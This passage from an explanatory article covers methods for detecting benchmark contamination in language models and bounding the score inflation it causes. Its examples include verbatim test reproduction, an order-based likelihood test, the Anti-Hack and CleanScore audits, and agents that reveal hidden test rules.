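| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
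| GPQA (main set) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 2.4% | 2.4% | 7.9% | 6.1% |
| MATH-500 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a Baidu model, often wrote out the next test questions in their original order. It also reproduced the misspelling "examble" from one HumanEval problem. Knowledge of the subject can't explain either behavior, so the model almost certainly trained on copies of these test sets. The order suggests that it trained on the test files rather than on scattered quotations from web pages.

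A model can occasionally match a benchmark's text without having trained on it. WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word, so a model that has just read one sentence can guess the other. All four models reproduced 13 to 14% of WinoGrande this way, and Qin and colleagues don't count these matches as evidence of leakage.

A low share doesn't rule out leakage. The matching rule excludes paraphrases and different but correct solutions. HumanEval+ uses HumanEval's problems with its own reference code, which probably explains why ERNIE's share fell from 96.3% on HumanEval to 6.1% on HumanEval+. A model may also have trained on an item without being able to reproduce it, and a chat model may not continue past its answer.

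The researchers then calculated an "Anti-Hack score" for each model by marking every reproduced item wrong. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models. MiMo lost 5.0 points, and the other two lost 1.5 and 1.3.

These losses don't measure score inflation, because a model might have solved some of the reproduced items anyway. ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%, but only 19.9% of the questions could still earn credit. The figures imply that ERNIE solved about 86% of the questions it didn't reproduce and 92% of those it did. If the questions it didn't reproduce were unseen and equally hard, the leak would have raised its score by only about five points. If they leaked too, the inflation could be larger. The Anti-Hack score gives no credit for a known leak, but it doesn't estimate the model's ability.

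Agents can also reveal leakage by mentioning hidden test rules that are not in their instructions. Qin and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which gives agents computer tasks and checks the results with hidden tests. In 14.3% of tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned what looked like such a rule, compared with 1.6% for its predecessor, Kimi K3. In one musical task, when the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. This evidence is weaker than a complete copied question because a model could guess some rules from common practice, and another language model judged the matches.

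Even when a model doesn't reproduce a benchmark's items, their order can provide evidence of a leak. Opoku and Banahene recommend a test by Oren and colleagues for auditors who want to prove a leak. The test compares the likelihood a model assigns to the benchmark in its published order with the likelihood it assigns to random orders. If the published order is arbitrary and the model wasn't trained on it, any order should have the same chance of scoring highest, so the published one would score higher than 99 random ones only 1% of the time. The questions are the same in every order, so their difficulty can't cause a false alarm. But the test can only detect a leak that kept at least part of the order.

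### Bounds on score inflation

An auditor who mainly wants to know whether a score is trustworthy can try to measure inflation directly. CleanScore, which Opoku and Banahene propose, requires only a record of which answers were right. The auditor rewords each public question twice, keeping the numbers, facts and answer the same, then subtracts the model's average score on the two new versions from its score on the public one. If the model gets the public version and one new version right, the difference is 1 − ½ = ½. The average difference over all questions is the model's advantage on the public wording.

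Part of this advantage may arise because the new versions are less clear or slightly harder. To estimate that part, the auditor also rewrites a set of private questions that no model can have seen and measures the same difference there. The rewriting effect may not be identical on the two sets, so the auditor adds an allowance ρ for the mismatch:

lower bound = L_public − U_private − ρ

upper bound = U_public − L_private + ρ

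L and U are the lower and upper ends of the confidence interval for each set. If the interval is −1 to 5 points for the public questions and −2 to 2 for the private ones, and ρ is 1 point, the advantage from exposure to the public wording lies between −4 and 8 points. This audit would not have found inflation, but it would have ruled out an advantage of more than 8 points.

Opoku and Banahene audited five open models on 200 questions each from GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark, and found no advantage that pointed to exposure. The upper bound on the advantage was about five points or less for four of the ten combinations of model and benchmark, and the highest was 21 points. The audit's rule for declaring a leak detected a planted ten-point advantage only 5 to 11% of the time, so the upper bounds are more informative than the absence of a positive finding.

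Even a low upper bound covers only the advantage tied to the exact wording. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned four models on the public wording of 100 questions, with four training runs per model. Accuracy rose by 25 points more on the leaked wording than on questions that hadn't leaked, and by 19 points on paraphrases that the models had never seen. CleanScore measures only the difference of about six points, because it assumes that a model will do worse on a new version of a question if its success depends on a leak. Opoku and Banahene estimate that CleanScore missed 76% of the effect (95% confidence interval: 50% to 113%).

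If the same share of inflation were visible in a released model, a visible advantage of at most five points would mean total inflation of at most about 21 points. If half the inflation were invisible, the limit would be 10 points, and if all of it were invisible, there would be no limit. A leak during pretraining might leave a different share visible than this deliberate fine-tuning did. The method can also miss memorization on ARC-Challenge because the new versions keep the original answer options, so a model that has memorized the right option can recognize it however the question is worded.
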